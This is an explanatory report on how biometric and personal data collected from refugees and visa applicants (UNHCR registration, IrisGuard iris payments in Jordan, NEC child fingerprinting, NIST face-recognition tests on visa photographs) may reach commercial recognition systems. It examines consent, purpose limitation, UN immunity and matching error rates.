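# How data collected from people in humanitarian need reaches commercial AI systems

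## What is collected from people in emergencies, and how it can reach an AI system

Humanitarian agencies collect detailed personal data from people who have fled war, lost their homes or run out of food. The largest collectors are the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR) and the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. They record names, family ties, locations, needs and, increasingly, biometric data from fingerprints, irises and faces. Crisis helplines record the words of people in acute distress. All of these people are under humanitarian duress, meaning that they must give data to get food, shelter, protection or crisis help and cannot realistically refuse.

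Companies supply much of the software that handles this data, and some of that software, such as face recognition, is AI. A company can process refugees' records for years without training its products on them, but it can also use the records to test or train a commercial system, or add them to that system's database. These arrangements look much alike from the outside, so this section begins with what an agency records and where the record goes.

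UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026) states that 1.9 million refugees and asylum-seekers were registered in 88 countries during 2025, down from 2.7 million in 2024. Records also accumulate from year to year. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Data of the Most Vulnerable People is the Least Protected*, an article that draws on research by Human Rights Watch, reports that one UN humanitarian database held data on 21.7 million people in late 2021, including biometrics for 9.8 million of them. A second UN agency controlled a system with data on roughly 63.8 million people in late 2020.

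### One family's registration

Under UNHCR's staff guidance, *Implementing registration within an identity management framework*, registration begins with counselling. An interviewer explains to the person being registered why UNHCR wants their data, warns them that basic biographical details may go to the host government, and describes the biometric scan to come. The interviewer also asks whether UNHCR may share their data with charities, other UN agencies and "commercial service providers".

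When UNHCR registers a family, an interviewer asks for names, dates of birth, marital status, country of origin, and how each child is related to the person being interviewed. The interviewer also scans any passport or family booklet the person still has and enters codes for "specific needs" such as a disability. All of this goes into proGres, the central registration database UNHCR first developed in 2003. According to UNHCR's *Emergency registration*, the emergency version of this interview takes 15 minutes on average for a family of five. Scanning everyone's irises adds four minutes, and taking both iris scans and fingerprints adds ten in total.

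Staff photograph every family member, including children, to passport standards, with a plain background, a neutral expression, even light and nobody else in the frame. These conditions also suit face recognition, so an archive of such photographs has technical value beyond printing identity cards.

The iris scanner in Jordan comes from the company IrisGuard, whose system captures both irises and the face. In most other places UNHCR uses its Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS), which it rolled out in 2015 with technology from the consulting firm Accenture, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR to seek provider for BIMS lightweight fingerprint and iris scanners*. Axel Haberkorn, writing for UNHCR, says BIMS collects ten fingerprints, images of both irises and a photograph from everyone aged five or over. He reports that it had gathered almost 12 million records.

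The software reduces each picture to a numerical summary, called a biometric template, and compares the templates instead of the pictures. A fingerprint template records the points where ridges end or meet (The Engine Room, *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector*, 2023), and an iris template is a string of bits.

Staff also compare each new arrival's record with all existing ones to find people registered twice, a process called deduplication. They use the global database if the site is online and a local one if it is not. If the mother has already registered in Jordan, UNHCR will not register her again. If she registered in another country, the two offices arrange to transfer her case.

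She leaves with an identity document and a ration card. Later, she collects her food or money by looking into an iris scanner at the camp supermarket's till or a Cairo Amman Bank cash machine. UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* describes EyeCloud, the IrisGuard framework behind these scans, through which aid organisations and financial firms can confirm by iris who someone is and what she is entitled to.

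| Step | Main holder of the record | Others who may receive or see it |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and documents | UNHCR, in proGres | Host government (basic biographical data); partner charities; donors and charities that use RAIS, a platform for tracking assistance |
| Photograph and biometrics | UNHCR, in BIMS or the IrisGuard system | Host government, especially where it runs registration; possibly the software supplier |
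| Deduplication | UNHCR | Partners and governments with access to BIMS |
| Card | The refugee, with the card's number in proGres | WFP and other partners that hand out aid against the card |
| Payment | UNHCR and the agency that pays | Shop, bank and IrisGuard, through EyeCloud |

The last column is less precise than the middle one because people can have access to data without keeping a copy. A charity worker who looks up a case on a screen, for example, may store nothing. Ryo Inoue, also writing for UNHCR, lists partners and governments among the users of BIMS, which shows that they have access but not that they hold the data. The distinction matters most here for the companies involved, but it is unclear from UNHCR's account of EyeCloud whether IrisGuard or the bank keeps a copy of any data.

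### Matching, and how errors multiply

In one-to-one matching, or verification, the mother presents her card and the software compares her iris with the single template on that card's record. In one-to-many matching, or identification, she makes no claim about who she is, and the software compares her iris with every template in the database. Deduplication uses one-to-many matching, and a purchase without a card or PIN presumably does too, since the software has only the iris to identify her by.

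Two scans of the same eye always differ a little, so the software scores how similar they are and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. A false match confuses two different people, and in a camp it can make an honest newcomer look like a fraud. A false non-match fails to recognise someone who has been scanned before, which can hold up a payment. Caribou's *User Journey Through Humanitarian Identification Systems*, a brief on digital identity in aid, reports that refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp have repeatedly complained of this.

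Now take a database of 2 million people and software with a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, which sounds very good. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, from the US standards agency, gives the chance that a search for someone who is not in the database will still produce a match. With N people in the database and a false match rate f, it is

1 − (1 − f)^N

When f is far smaller than 1/N, this probability is close to N × f. That approximation doesn't hold in the example, where N × f, the expected number of false matches per search, is 2. The chance of at least one false match is about 86%.

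An agency would have to compare everyone with everyone to clean a list it had never deduplicated, and this would produce far more false matches. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of 2 million people has just under 2 trillion pairs. If one in a million of those pairs is a false match, there are about 2 million false matches, or about one for every person on the list.

John Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), treats false matches within a group as a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. At a false match rate of one in a million, comparing 1,177 people with one another is enough to make at least one false match more likely than not. His general formula is N ≈ √(1.386/f), where N is the number of people and f is the false match rate. Keeping the chance of any false match among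 2 million people to about even requires a rate of about one in 2.9 trillion.

Simple multiplication does not work for every system. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, and that some adjust their scores so that false matches do not grow with the database. Iris systems also tighten their threshold as they grow. A Cambridge University web page, *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, puts the chance of a false match at 1 in 4 million when the software tolerates disagreement in 33% of the bits, and at 1 in 13 billion when it tolerates 29%. Multiplying a brochure's "one in a million" by the size of an iris database may therefore count the same growth twice. Even at 1 in 13 billion, though, the 2 trillion pairs would yield about 150 false matches if only one eye were compared. Daugman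 calculates that requiring both eyes to match lowers the rate to around 10⁻²⁰, which leaves practically none.

Daugman is much more critical of face recognition, and argues that using it to find duplicate registrations across a whole country would produce an overwhelming number of false matches. His own algorithms are for irises, so he is not a neutral judge, and vendors now report far lower error rates for faces than the one false match in 1,000 he uses. But his arithmetic applies to any biometric, and it now matters in practice. Biometric Update's *UNHCR looks to face biometrics as QR code standard advances* reported in July 2026 that UNHCR, short of money and registration staff, plans to use face matching for remote checks on families and may also use it for deduplication.

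Small error rates take enormous samples to measure. *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets* (Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that measuring an error rate f to within about 6% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes at least 1,000/f comparisons. For a rate of one in a million, that means a billion comparisons between different people, which about 45,000 people would supply if each were compared with all the others. The rate that a 2-million-person list needs, one in 2.9 trillion, would take almost 3 quadrillion comparisons, or every pair among some 76 million people. Even that is optimistic, because the rule treats all pairs as independent, and pairs that share a person are not.

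Theory can replace some of this. By 2003 researchers had enough iris images for only about 10 million comparisons, and Daugman extrapolated from those to estimate the rates of far rarer errors. He recalls that people mostly disbelieved his figures. NIST researchers later ran 1.2 trillion comparisons, and the measured rates agreed closely with the predictions. They used 3.9 million iris images from one real population and 315,000 from another, remote one. The separation mattered because one person enrolled under two names looks exactly like a false match, and one such case can spoil the measurement.

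To measure false non-matches, testers need repeat scans of the same people. Aid agencies routinely produce these, since refugees who collect aid by fingerprint or iris are scanned each time, and UNHCR recommends updating children's biometrics every two to three years. Laboratory tests with volunteers rarely involve as many people or span as many years, and they are even less likely to include dust and worn fingertips. Companies that sell recognition software therefore have good reason to want this data, but that is not evidence that they have obtained it.

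### Four uses of data in an AI system

| Use | What happens to the data | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | It sits in a company's software on the client's behalf, and the company does not learn from it for its own products | A contract, plus technical records of where the data is and who can read it |
| Evaluation | Engineers run an algorithm on it and count the errors | A test report or dataset description that identifies the source |
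| Training | A model's parameters are learned or adjusted from it | Training records, an admission by the company, or a regulator's finding |
| Search gallery | Software compares new faces, irises or fingerprints with it | System documents or search logs that show the records in the searched set |

BIMS could be an example of hosting, but Accenture's involvement is not enough to show that it is. An agency can run a supplier's software on its own machines, and the supplier may then never handle any records. Confirming hosting would require knowing who operates the servers, and ruling out training would require knowing what the contract allows and what the engineers did.

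At the workshop where UNHCR described its plans, the face recognition company Innovatrics presented an evaluation of one of its algorithms. Biometric Update reported that the company ran the algorithm on a dataset of visa photographs, with the threshold set for one false match in a million, and that it failed to recognise 0.28% of genuine pairs. A test like this does not change the model's parameters, but it has commercial value because a low error rate helps sell software. If engineers see where an algorithm fails, revise it and test it again on the same faces, those faces have also shaped the product, even though they were never in a training set.

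Training changes the model itself. Caribou describes recognition systems that learn from faces across a wide range of ages so that they can still match a person to a photograph taken years earlier. Photographs of refugee children taken every few years would suit this kind of training, but Caribou describes the technique only in general and does not allege that anyone has used such photographs. Contracts often cause confusion here, because a clause that lets a supplier use data to "improve its services" proves that the supplier had permission but not that it acted on it. Proving that training never took place is harder still and usually means trusting the company's own records.

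People's data can be used in a search gallery without training a model on it, and the model that runs the search may have been trained on data from entirely different people. UNHCR gives the US government biometrics of refugees who seek resettlement there. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute article, the government keeps them, even for people it never admits, in systems it shares with agencies for immigration enforcement, criminal investigation and defence. This may be the most dangerous of the four uses for the refugee, because a match leads to a named person.

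### Consent, purpose and retention

Under UNHCR's definition of consent, a person must understand what will happen to the data and be "able to refuse or withdraw without adverse consequences". A mother who needs food for four children seems unlikely to meet that condition. UNHCR's guidance describes registration as voluntary, but allows her to refuse biometrics only on "legitimate grounds" tied to her personal situation. Where the host government runs registration, even that depends on government policy. UNHCR also states that a refusal does not end her right to protection and that staff should find another way for her to receive aid, but it is unclear how many people in a queue would test that. An aid worker in Somalia, quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute article, compared asking for consent in these conditions to "dangling a lollipop". Charities face pressure too, and some of their staff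 said that UN agencies and donor governments had told them they would lose funding if they refused to collect and share data.

Some organisations rely instead on "vital interest", the argument that a person's survival depends on the data. For sensitive data such as biometrics, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts this basis only when the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That covers an unconscious patient but not an adult who has just answered questions for 15 minutes, so most organisations fall back on consent. UNHCR also appeals to public duty. It told Human Rights Watch that it registers people to help governments meet their duty to protect refugees, and that governments have a right to know who is on their territory. This argument has the merit of not assuming that refugees had a choice, but it makes their protection depend entirely on limits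 to what the agency may do with their data afterwards.

Purpose limitation is the main rule about afterwards. Under it, an organisation may use personal data only for the stated purpose or one compatible with it. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, separate the two halves. They find the first, stating a purpose, rather weak, because a skilled lawyer can make almost any lawful purpose specific enough. The second half, compatibility, binds harder. Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out the test for a new use that rests on neither consent nor a specific law, and lists five things to weigh:

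- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the person and the collector
- the nature of the data, with special care for sensitive kinds such as biometrics
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption, or codes in place of names

Suppose a supplier wants to use iris scans that an agency collected for food distribution to improve its commercial product. On the first point, it could cite Biega and Finck, who suggest that two purposes might count as compatible when data that improves one also improves the other. Better matching would presumably help the camp as well as the company's other customers. The remaining points mostly go against the supplier: the person depended on the collector for food, the data is among the most sensitive, and she could not have expected this use. Strong safeguards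 would help the supplier's case but probably not be enough. It might do better to call the work research, because the GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible if certain safeguards are in place.

A retention limit, the point at which data must be deleted, is easier to state and check. Biega and Finck note that in 2020 Spain's data protection authority fined a bank that was still processing customers' data sixteen years after the business relationship had ended. Registration during a long displacement has no such clear end. A refugee renews her documents, reports births and perhaps applies for resettlement, and each event gives the agency a reason to keep her file. Her irises hardly change, so an old scan stays almost as useful as a new one. Deletion also gets harder once a model has been trained on the data, because erasing the file does not undo the training.

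Long retention makes function creep possible, which is the gradual use of a system or dataset for purposes other than its original one. The Engine Room, a nonprofit, traces the risk to the nature of biometrics, because the fingerprint that gets someone a food parcel can also be used to track her, and she cannot change it. Templates help because the original image is harder to recover from them, but they do not prevent every kind of reuse. Function creep could happen with UNHCR's photographs, which the agency used mainly to print documents and cards, according to Haberkorn. If it now runs face matching on the pictures it already has, millions of people who were photographed for a card will be in a searchable database.

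### Why national law often does not apply

A person in France whose supermarket misused her fingerprints could complain to a regulator or sue, but a refugee in Jordan has no equivalent route against UNHCR. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN, including UNHCR, immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN waives it, and makes its archives inviolable. This was meant to stop governments from using their courts and police to interfere with UN work, and it helps protect refugees because a host government's court cannot simply order UNHCR to hand over their files. It also means that, however good a country's data protection law is, its regulator cannot inspect UNHCR's databases or fine the agency, and a refugee cannot sue UNHCR over a breach.

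Charities, banks and software companies do not acquire the UN's immunity just by working with a UN agency, and their own countries' laws generally still bind them. However, the Convention also covers UN property held by others, so it is open to dispute whether the immunity extends to records that a contractor holds for an agency. Each UN agency writes its own rules on consent, purpose and retention.

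## 2002–2019: refugee registration as a market and test site for biometric companies

### Afghan returnees in Pakistan

In September 2002 UNHCR installed an iris scanner at Takhtabaig, a centre near Peshawar in Pakistan for Afghan refugees on their way home. The Taliban had fallen the year before, and 1.5 million people had returned from Pakistan with UNHCR's help since March. Each received $5 to $30 for transport, and families also got wheat, soap and plastic sheeting. Some people, whom UNHCR called "recyclers", took the grant, crossed back into Pakistan and applied again.

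Before the scanner arrived, staff relied on interviews, family photographs and their own memory for faces. UNHCR's *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology* (2002) reports that staff had turned away more than 396,000 false claimants and saved over $8 million in travel money. They did this without the scanner, which had been running for less than a week. Not all of these people were claiming a second time. UNHCR's *Afghanistan* (2003) reports that more than 70,000 families were rejected in 2002, of whom more than 20,000 were coming through a second time.

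The American company Iridian Technologies equipped the trial. According to IT World Canada, a Swiss company, BioID Technologies, developed the application and managed enrolment with local staff. The software compared each new iris with all those stored on a local server. If it found no match, it stored the iris as a code and issued a number. If it found a match, it raised an alarm and showed the number from the earlier visit. The process took 20 seconds. The centres' servers exchanged records only every 24 to 48 hours, so someone who travelled quickly between two centres could presumably have claimed at both.

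UNHCR published early results, and *U.N. Afghan Aid Program Relies on Iris Scanning*, a 2003 Associated Press report in Government Technology, adds figures for the trial period.

| Period | People scanned | Repeat claims reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2002 | over 1,500 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 October 2002 | over 500 | 13 | 2.6% |
| October to December 2002 | about 15,000 | about 200 | 1.3% |
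| First year, to October 2003 | about 202,000 | about 1,000 | 0.5% |

The scans were compulsory except for people with physical impediments and children too young to use the equipment. UNHCR began with people over 16, later included those over 12, and in July 2003 lowered the limit to six, saying that adults were taking children on repeated trips to collect more aid. Samina, an 18-year-old in a burqa who was waiting at Takhtabaig, told the Associated Press that showing her face to strangers was against her tradition. "But we have to go home and this is the only way," she said.

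UNHCR reported in 2003 that the system had "performed flawlessly", but its announcements give no error rate and count every match as a repeat claim. Some 202,000 people make about 20 billion pairs, so the false match rate could have been at most about one in 20 million, if all 1,000 matches were false. At the rate in the previous section, 1 in 13 billion, the system would have made one or two false matches. The actual number depends largely on the threshold, which UNHCR's announcements also leave out. Missed repeat claimants are even harder to count, because the system would have stored them as new people.

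A University of Cambridge page on iris recognition gives a figure of some 800,000 people processed, and the database had grown to well over four million images by 2021. At a false match rate of 1 in 13 billion, a database of four million people would produce about 600 false matches if the software compared one eye per person across every pair of people.

Anyone falsely matched had little chance of proving it. UNHCR stored each iris code without a name, age or destination so that it could be used only to catch repeat claims. Katja Lindskov Jacobsen, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, and Karl Steinacker, who once ran UNHCR's registration and biometrics work, write in PRIO's *Contingency Planning in the Digital Age* that a returnee therefore could not show that the stored iris belonged to someone else, and that staff could not overrule the machine. They say this problem took fifteen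 years to come to light. UNHCR's report from the first days mentions "further checks" on two of the people it turned away, so staff may sometimes have had other evidence, though one staff member, Rifaat Tajik, was already saying that "the machine can't make a mistake".

UNHCR has not used the nameless design elsewhere. The design made it harder to trace a particular refugee, but it would not have prevented technical reuse, because engineers can test or train a matching algorithm on iris images without knowing whose they are. Jacobsen and Steinacker criticized UNHCR for still having the images almost two decades later and urged it to prepare to destroy them. They do not allege that any company used the images to test or train an algorithm.

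### Jordan: from registration to the supermarket till

IrisGuard, founded in Jordan in 2001, was selling iris recognition to governments and banks well before it worked with refugees. Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty report in *Re-assembling the surveillable refugee body in the era of data-craving* (2020) that its first major contract was in the United Arab Emirates, where its system helped border officers recognise deported workers who came back with new documents.

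Syrians began arriving in Jordan in large numbers in 2012. IFC's *Private Sector and Refugees* (2019), a report from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, recounts how IrisGuard's founder, Imad Malhas, approached UNHCR to ask about its biggest registration problems, and UNHCR named duplicate registrations. IrisGuard offered a price low enough to help UNHCR buy locally and quickly, with free installation and support. UNHCR began using IrisGuard's scanners for registration in 2013. The report is favourable to IrisGuard, which is also an IFC client.

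The same scans soon served for payments. By 2017, according to Wamda's *In the blink of an eye* (2017), about 200 cash machines in Jordan could recognise refugees by iris, and WFP had 34 scanners for its food programme. A purchase in a camp shop works like this:

1. The shopper looks into a camera at the till instead of presenting a card.
2. The system compares her iris with the templates in UNHCR's database.
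3. If it finds a match, it checks her balance through Jordan Ahli Bank and the payments company MEPS, as described in Biometric Update's *UN WFP trials iris-based biometrics payment system for food assistance program*.
4. It approves the purchase and prints a receipt, and the shop receives an electronic payment from WFP.

At a cash machine, the bank passes the iris scan to UNHCR's database and waits for authorisation before it pays out. Malhas told Wamda that the bank never has access to the iris pattern. He said that names, sex and nationality stay hidden during the process and only a case number is visible. IFC also reports that shops receive no personal information.

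IrisGuard's own access to the data is less certain. Simon Reed, a director of IrisGuard, said in Context's *In Jordan, refugees scan irises to collect aid. But is it ethical?* that the company keeps no data on the refugees. But Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty found that the company claimed on its website that more than 2.3 million refugees had been registered on its biometric database. The company may have been loosely describing UNHCR's database, which runs IrisGuard's software. The digital rights group Access Now asked the company who could access the payment system's database, and had received no reply after 14 days.

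Payments produce a second kind of data: records of withdrawals and purchases. Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty cite a review for UNHCR which noted that the times and places of cash withdrawals could be used to analyse households' purchasing power. They write that WFP's system in the camps permanently stores purchases on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes past entries hard to alter. WFP and UNHCR can both read it.

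Malhas also responded to worries about reuse by saying that IrisGuard encrypts and "permutes" each template. This seems to mean scrambling it differently at each site, so that templates stolen from two banks would have nothing in common and a thief would find it harder to link them. The scrambling would help less against misuse by whoever controls it, and it would not protect any original images that someone had kept.

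He also made a bolder, political argument. Liz, in *IrisGuard, the World Food Programme, and the UN Refugee Agency*, quotes him as saying that people who flee war become citizens of "a country called UNHCR", and asking whether that country does not have a right to own its citizens' data. Somebody does have to keep records for people whose own state has failed them, but refugees cannot vote UNHCR out or take it to court, as citizens of an ordinary country may be able to do with their government. Even a legitimate public register would not give a supplier any right to the data.

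Accounts differ on whether refugees could refuse biometric scans. In 2017 Wamda reported that camp residents who wanted WFP's help had to use the scanners unless they were exempt, for example because they had eye problems or were too old to shop for themselves. Of 107,000 people, 1,400 were exempt. UNHCR spokesman Roland Schoenbauer later told Context that refugees who opted out would get the same level of assistance. The rules may have changed by then, or he may have meant that people could get aid another way. He also said that UNHCR "doesn't share biometric data with anybody under the sun". That is hard to reconcile with the agency's transfers of resettlement candidates' biometrics to the US government, which a 2019 agreement made official, according to Loiselle's *UNHCR and Biometrics*.

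### What the companies gained

Revenue, the most obvious gain for the companies, was modest. In UNHCR's lists of contracts worth over $100,000, Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty found nine for IrisGuard between 2014 and 2018, worth $3.3 million in all. Accenture, which built UNHCR's other biometric system, BIMS, received 21 contracts worth $6.7 million. Malhas told IFC that IrisGuard's refugee work was not profitable and was unlikely to become so.

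He did see value in showing what the technology could do. A company whose technology has registered millions of refugees can cite that work to potential customers, so the free installation seems reasonable. In 2018 IrisGuard signed its agreement with IFC to put its technology in more cash machines and shops across Jordan, and in 2019 it won work paying refugees in Iraq. Goldman Sachs invested in IrisGuard in 2017, but the private equity firm Growthgate had invested in 2010, before the company had any refugee business. The link between refugee work and other business is more direct for Accenture. In 2016 the agency that runs the EU's border databases invited it to a workshop to discuss how its UNHCR contract might inspire the use of those databases.

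A deployment also shows a company how its product performs outside the laboratory. Before the wider rollout of BIMS, UNHCR and Accenture tested it in 2013 at the Dzaleka refugee camp in Malawi, capturing the fingerprints, irises and faces of 17,000 people. Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty say the system was developed through these tests.

Refugees in Jordan have described problems with the iris scanners. Sameera Sabbouh, a mother of two, told Context that the scanner needs two or three attempts to recognise her. Liz cites a small study in which a refugee said that people in their fifties could wait half an hour or more, and that her mother had needed eye drops before the scanner could recognise her. IrisGuard could presumably have learned a lot from logs of such failures, but it is not clear that it received any.

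The fourth possible gain, images for improving the algorithm, would matter most for AI, but assurances such as Reed's that he doesn't keep data are evidence against it. UNHCR's contract lists give the value of each contract but not its terms on product improvement, so they don't settle the question. IrisGuard's gains in revenue and promotional value are documented, but it is only suspected of training on refugees' irises.

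### Fingerprinting young children

Some companies have openly developed products on people receiving aid. In June 2019 the Japanese technology company NEC (2019) announced an agreement to identify children by fingerprint so that more of them would be vaccinated. Its partners were Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and Simprints, a nonprofit biometrics company founded at the University of Cambridge.

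Small children are hard to fingerprint because their skin is soft and the ridges shift when they press on a scanner, so adults' prints are a poor substitute for theirs when engineers develop the software. The ACN Newswire announcement *Gavi, NEC, and Simprints to deploy world's first scalable child fingerprint identification* attributes a 99% success rate to NEC's optimisation of its engine for infants and the use of images taken with Simprints scanners. NEC therefore used such images at least to measure performance, and may also have tuned the engine on them. The wording does not make clear whether any of the images served as training data, or whose fingers they came from.

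NEC later described a 12-month test, starting in January 2020, with about 5,000 children under five in Bangladesh and 15,000 children in Tanzania. The test was meant to show whether the system would work in the harshest environments, and NEC said success would give it "a major foothold". Biometric Update's *Simprints hiring consultant to evaluate biometrics pilot for young children in Bangladesh* describes the project as research and development to "build and pilot" the technology.

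The planned safeguards were clearer than in the Afghan programme. Health Policy Watch's *New Gavi Partnership Deploying Biometric Technology To Expand Child Vaccine Coverage* reported that caregivers would give informed consent and that Simprints would store the biometric records. Parents at a vaccination clinic are probably also freer to refuse than people queuing for food in a camp. But consent to fingerprinting for a vaccination record would not automatically cover using the fingerprints to improve NEC's engine.

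The children may benefit as well as the companies. Clinic staff who can find a child's record know which vaccines are due, and Gavi reports that the later use of Simprints in Ghana has created over 65,000 medical records without duplicates and reduced health workers' workload.

### Experiments on people who cannot refuse

Jacobsen has argued since 2010 that projects like these are experiments. In *Making design safe for citizens*, she contends that the Afghan programme not only controlled who received grants but also exposed failures in iris recognition and "corrected the technology's performance". Refugees thus bore the risks of an immature technology that wealthier countries could later adopt in a safer form.

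*Do no harm* (Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald, 2017) describes a proper experiment as a structured process for finding out whether something works. It argues that most industries that can seriously harm people have to test a product before using it at scale, but aid agencies can skip this step by calling a project "innovation" and pointing to the emergency. Companies can then try products on people who have little recourse if things go wrong, partly because the UN is immune from lawsuits. Even a failed trial can give the company useful data. The paper also cites a colonial precedent, in which British officials in Bengal fingerprinted pensioners to make sure they collected their money only once.

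UNHCR called the 2002 scheme a test and made it compulsory for every adult who came through Takhtabaig. Afghans who refused the scan risked losing the money for their journey home, whereas volunteers in a medical trial can normally leave without losing ordinary treatment.

The argument is weaker on how new the technology was and on what companies gained from the programmes. Airports had used iris recognition for years by 2002, and by 2013 IrisGuard had run it at borders and in banks. Dust, heat and millions of new users still made the refugee programmes uncertain, but UNHCR was using a known method. A company can improve a product by fixing a camera mount or retraining operators, so better performance after a deployment does not show that anyone trained an algorithm on the scans. The child fingerprint project fits the description of product development better than the Jordan programme does,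 even though its safeguards look stronger.

### The agencies' case, and the evidence on fraud

Aid agencies reply that biometrics prevent fraud, speed up payments and let people without papers prove who they are. Each of these claims has some merit. A UNHCR worker in Jordan told Lemberg-Pedersen and Haioty that a woman heading a household could collect cash whenever she liked instead of queuing on a Monday morning. According to WFP, a lost payment card could take two weeks to replace. In Azraq camp, Mohammad Jabbar al-Helak told Context that the scanner was "better than before by far".

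However, much of the improvement comes from paying cash through banks, which does not require an iris scan. In Biometric Update's *UN using IrisGuard iris recognition devices to aid Syrian refugees*, UNHCR's Andrew Harper praises the system because his agency no longer needs staff for procurement, transport and warehousing. A card would save the same work. WFP's figure of $2.5 million saved in bank fees, reported by Context, likewise measures the cost of payments, not fraud. Liz reports that about two-thirds of refugees in the small Jordanian study preferred a card, mainly because a relative could use it for them. The scanner's particular advantage is that nobody can lose, steal or sell an iris. A scan can prove who someone is only if a name is kept with it, so the Afghan system, which kept no names, could not provide proof of identity.

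The evidence on fraud is limited. UNHCR expected the Afghan trial to cost about $2 per person. At that price, scanning 202,000 people would have cost some $400,000. The 1,000 people caught making repeat claims would have received at most $30,000 in cash, plus food and household goods. Each repeat claim would have had to be worth $400 for the detections alone to cover the cost.

Deterrence could change this. If a repeat claim cost the agencies $50 in all, the scheme would have needed to deter about 7,000 more people to break even. That is plausible, because more than 20,000 families had tried to claim twice the year before. The fall in the detection rate, from 1.3% in the trial to 0.5% over the first year, is also consistent with deterrence. But it could have other causes, and UNHCR had no comparable group of unscanned returnees.

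Later evidence is inconclusive. Liz cites a study that found fewer than 500 duplicates among 500,000 refugees registered in Ethiopia, or under 0.1%, and some may have been mistakes. According to Liz, UN auditors who examined BIMS in 2016 could not tell whether it was delivering its promised benefits, because UNHCR had set no clear measures for them. They also found that the agency had not properly documented why it chose a system using both irises and fingerprints, which cost an estimated $600,000 more than one using a single biometric.

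UNHCR also had a financial reason to want the scans. Voluntary contributions make up 85% of its budget, and in a publication that Loiselle quotes, UNHCR called iris scanning "important in securing the support and confidence of donors". If donors gave more because they trusted the count, the system could have paid for itself even where it caught very few people.

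## 2005–2024: immigration photographs as test data for commercial face recognition

For more than a decade, NIST, the US standards agency, has tested companies' face recognition software on millions of photographs that immigrants and visa applicants provided in order to enter or stay in the United States. This testing is established, whereas nobody has shown that a company trained its software on refugees' irises. Most visa applicants are tourists, students, workers or relatives rather than refugees, and many of them could have chosen not to come if they disliked the terms. But some of the other people in NIST's collection probably are refugees, and the same rules cover everyone in it.

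### The State Department's letters

The U.S. Department of State (2005) began with fingerprints, in a letter that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, later obtained through a freedom of information request. The prints were "slaps", taken by pressing several fingers on the scanner at once. NIST wanted to use them to evaluate software that splits such an image into individual fingerprints, and also planned to help developers of the FBI's next fingerprint system evaluate their algorithms.

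In December 2010 Patrick Grother of NIST asked for visa photographs too, and the department agreed in April 2011. The first purpose in its letter is "comparative testing of commercial facial recognition algorithms". The letter also covers research into how accuracy varies with ethnicity, type of image and the time between two photographs. NIST would share its results with the department.

The obstacle was section 222(f) of the Immigration and Nationality Act, which makes visa records confidential and lets the government use them only to make, change, administer or enforce the country's laws, including those on immigration and nationality. The department decided that giving the photographs to NIST counted as administering the law. It did not explain why, but it expected the results to help its own face recognition operations. Presumably it reasoned that consular staff need good software to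 check applicants and can learn from a test which software is good.

The department did later use the results this way. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* reports that the department chose the company IDEMIA to screen passport applications and cited IDEMIA's accuracy in NIST's tests. Still, this reading of the law is very loose, because almost any government research on visa records could help administer some law. The tests also help companies sell to customers who have nothing to do with visas.

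NIST accepted these conditions in August 2011:

- Only staff who need the photographs for their work may have access, and they must first complete training and sign a form.
- NIST must keep the department informed about contractors and staff on loan from other agencies who have access.
- NIST may not give the photographs to anyone outside, even Congress or a court, unless section 222(f) permits it and the department consents beforehand.
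- The two agencies hold regular calls and review the arrangement every year.

These rules are sensible for keeping the photographs secret, but they set no date for deleting them and don't require anyone to tell the applicants or ask their permission. As a result, the photographs have stayed in use for a long time. NIST's *daon_001*, an April 2026 report card on one company's software, shows that the agency is still testing with visa images from a study it published in 2014, so anyone photographed as a baby is now at least eleven or twelve.

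The purpose has also widened. The 2011 letter ties all the work to face recognition, but the 2014 study, by Ngan and Grother, tested software that estimates a person's age. They list "age-adaptive targeted marketing" among the potential uses of such software, and that use has little to do with administering immigration law. The department may have given separate permission for this study, but if the study relied on the 2011 letter alone, this looks like function creep.

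### How a NIST test works

The tests were known as the Face Recognition Vendor Test until NIST split and renamed them. The basic one-to-one test goes like this:

1. A company sends NIST a finished algorithm. It can do so once every four months, according to Seventh Sense's *What is NIST FRVT 1:1 verification*, a guide by a face recognition company.
2. NIST runs the algorithm on pairs of photographs that the company never sees, and records a similarity score for each pair. NIST knows which pairs show the same person, but the algorithm does not.
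3. NIST sets a threshold that allows a chosen rate of false matches, and counts how many genuine pairs fall below it.
4. NIST publishes the error rates, and companies must agree to this when they enter.

Suppose the algorithm scores a million pairs of photographs of different people, and NIST wants a false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 30th highest, so 30 of these pairs are wrongly accepted as matches. If the algorithm also scores 10,000 pairs in which both photographs show the same person, and 50 of them fall below that threshold, its false non-match rate is 0.5%. Fixing the false match rate lets NIST compare companies whose software scores similarity on different scales.

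### What companies learn without seeing the images

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) state in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that they did not train any algorithms, nor did they invite developers to retrain theirs on NIST's images. The developers did not receive the test photographs, so they could not train on them.

The company gets back detailed results. The April 2026 report card breaks down the errors of Daon's age estimator by age, sex, region of birth and type of photograph. Since 2017, NIST has given developers of one-to-one algorithms their results by demographic group, hoping they would fix the differences.

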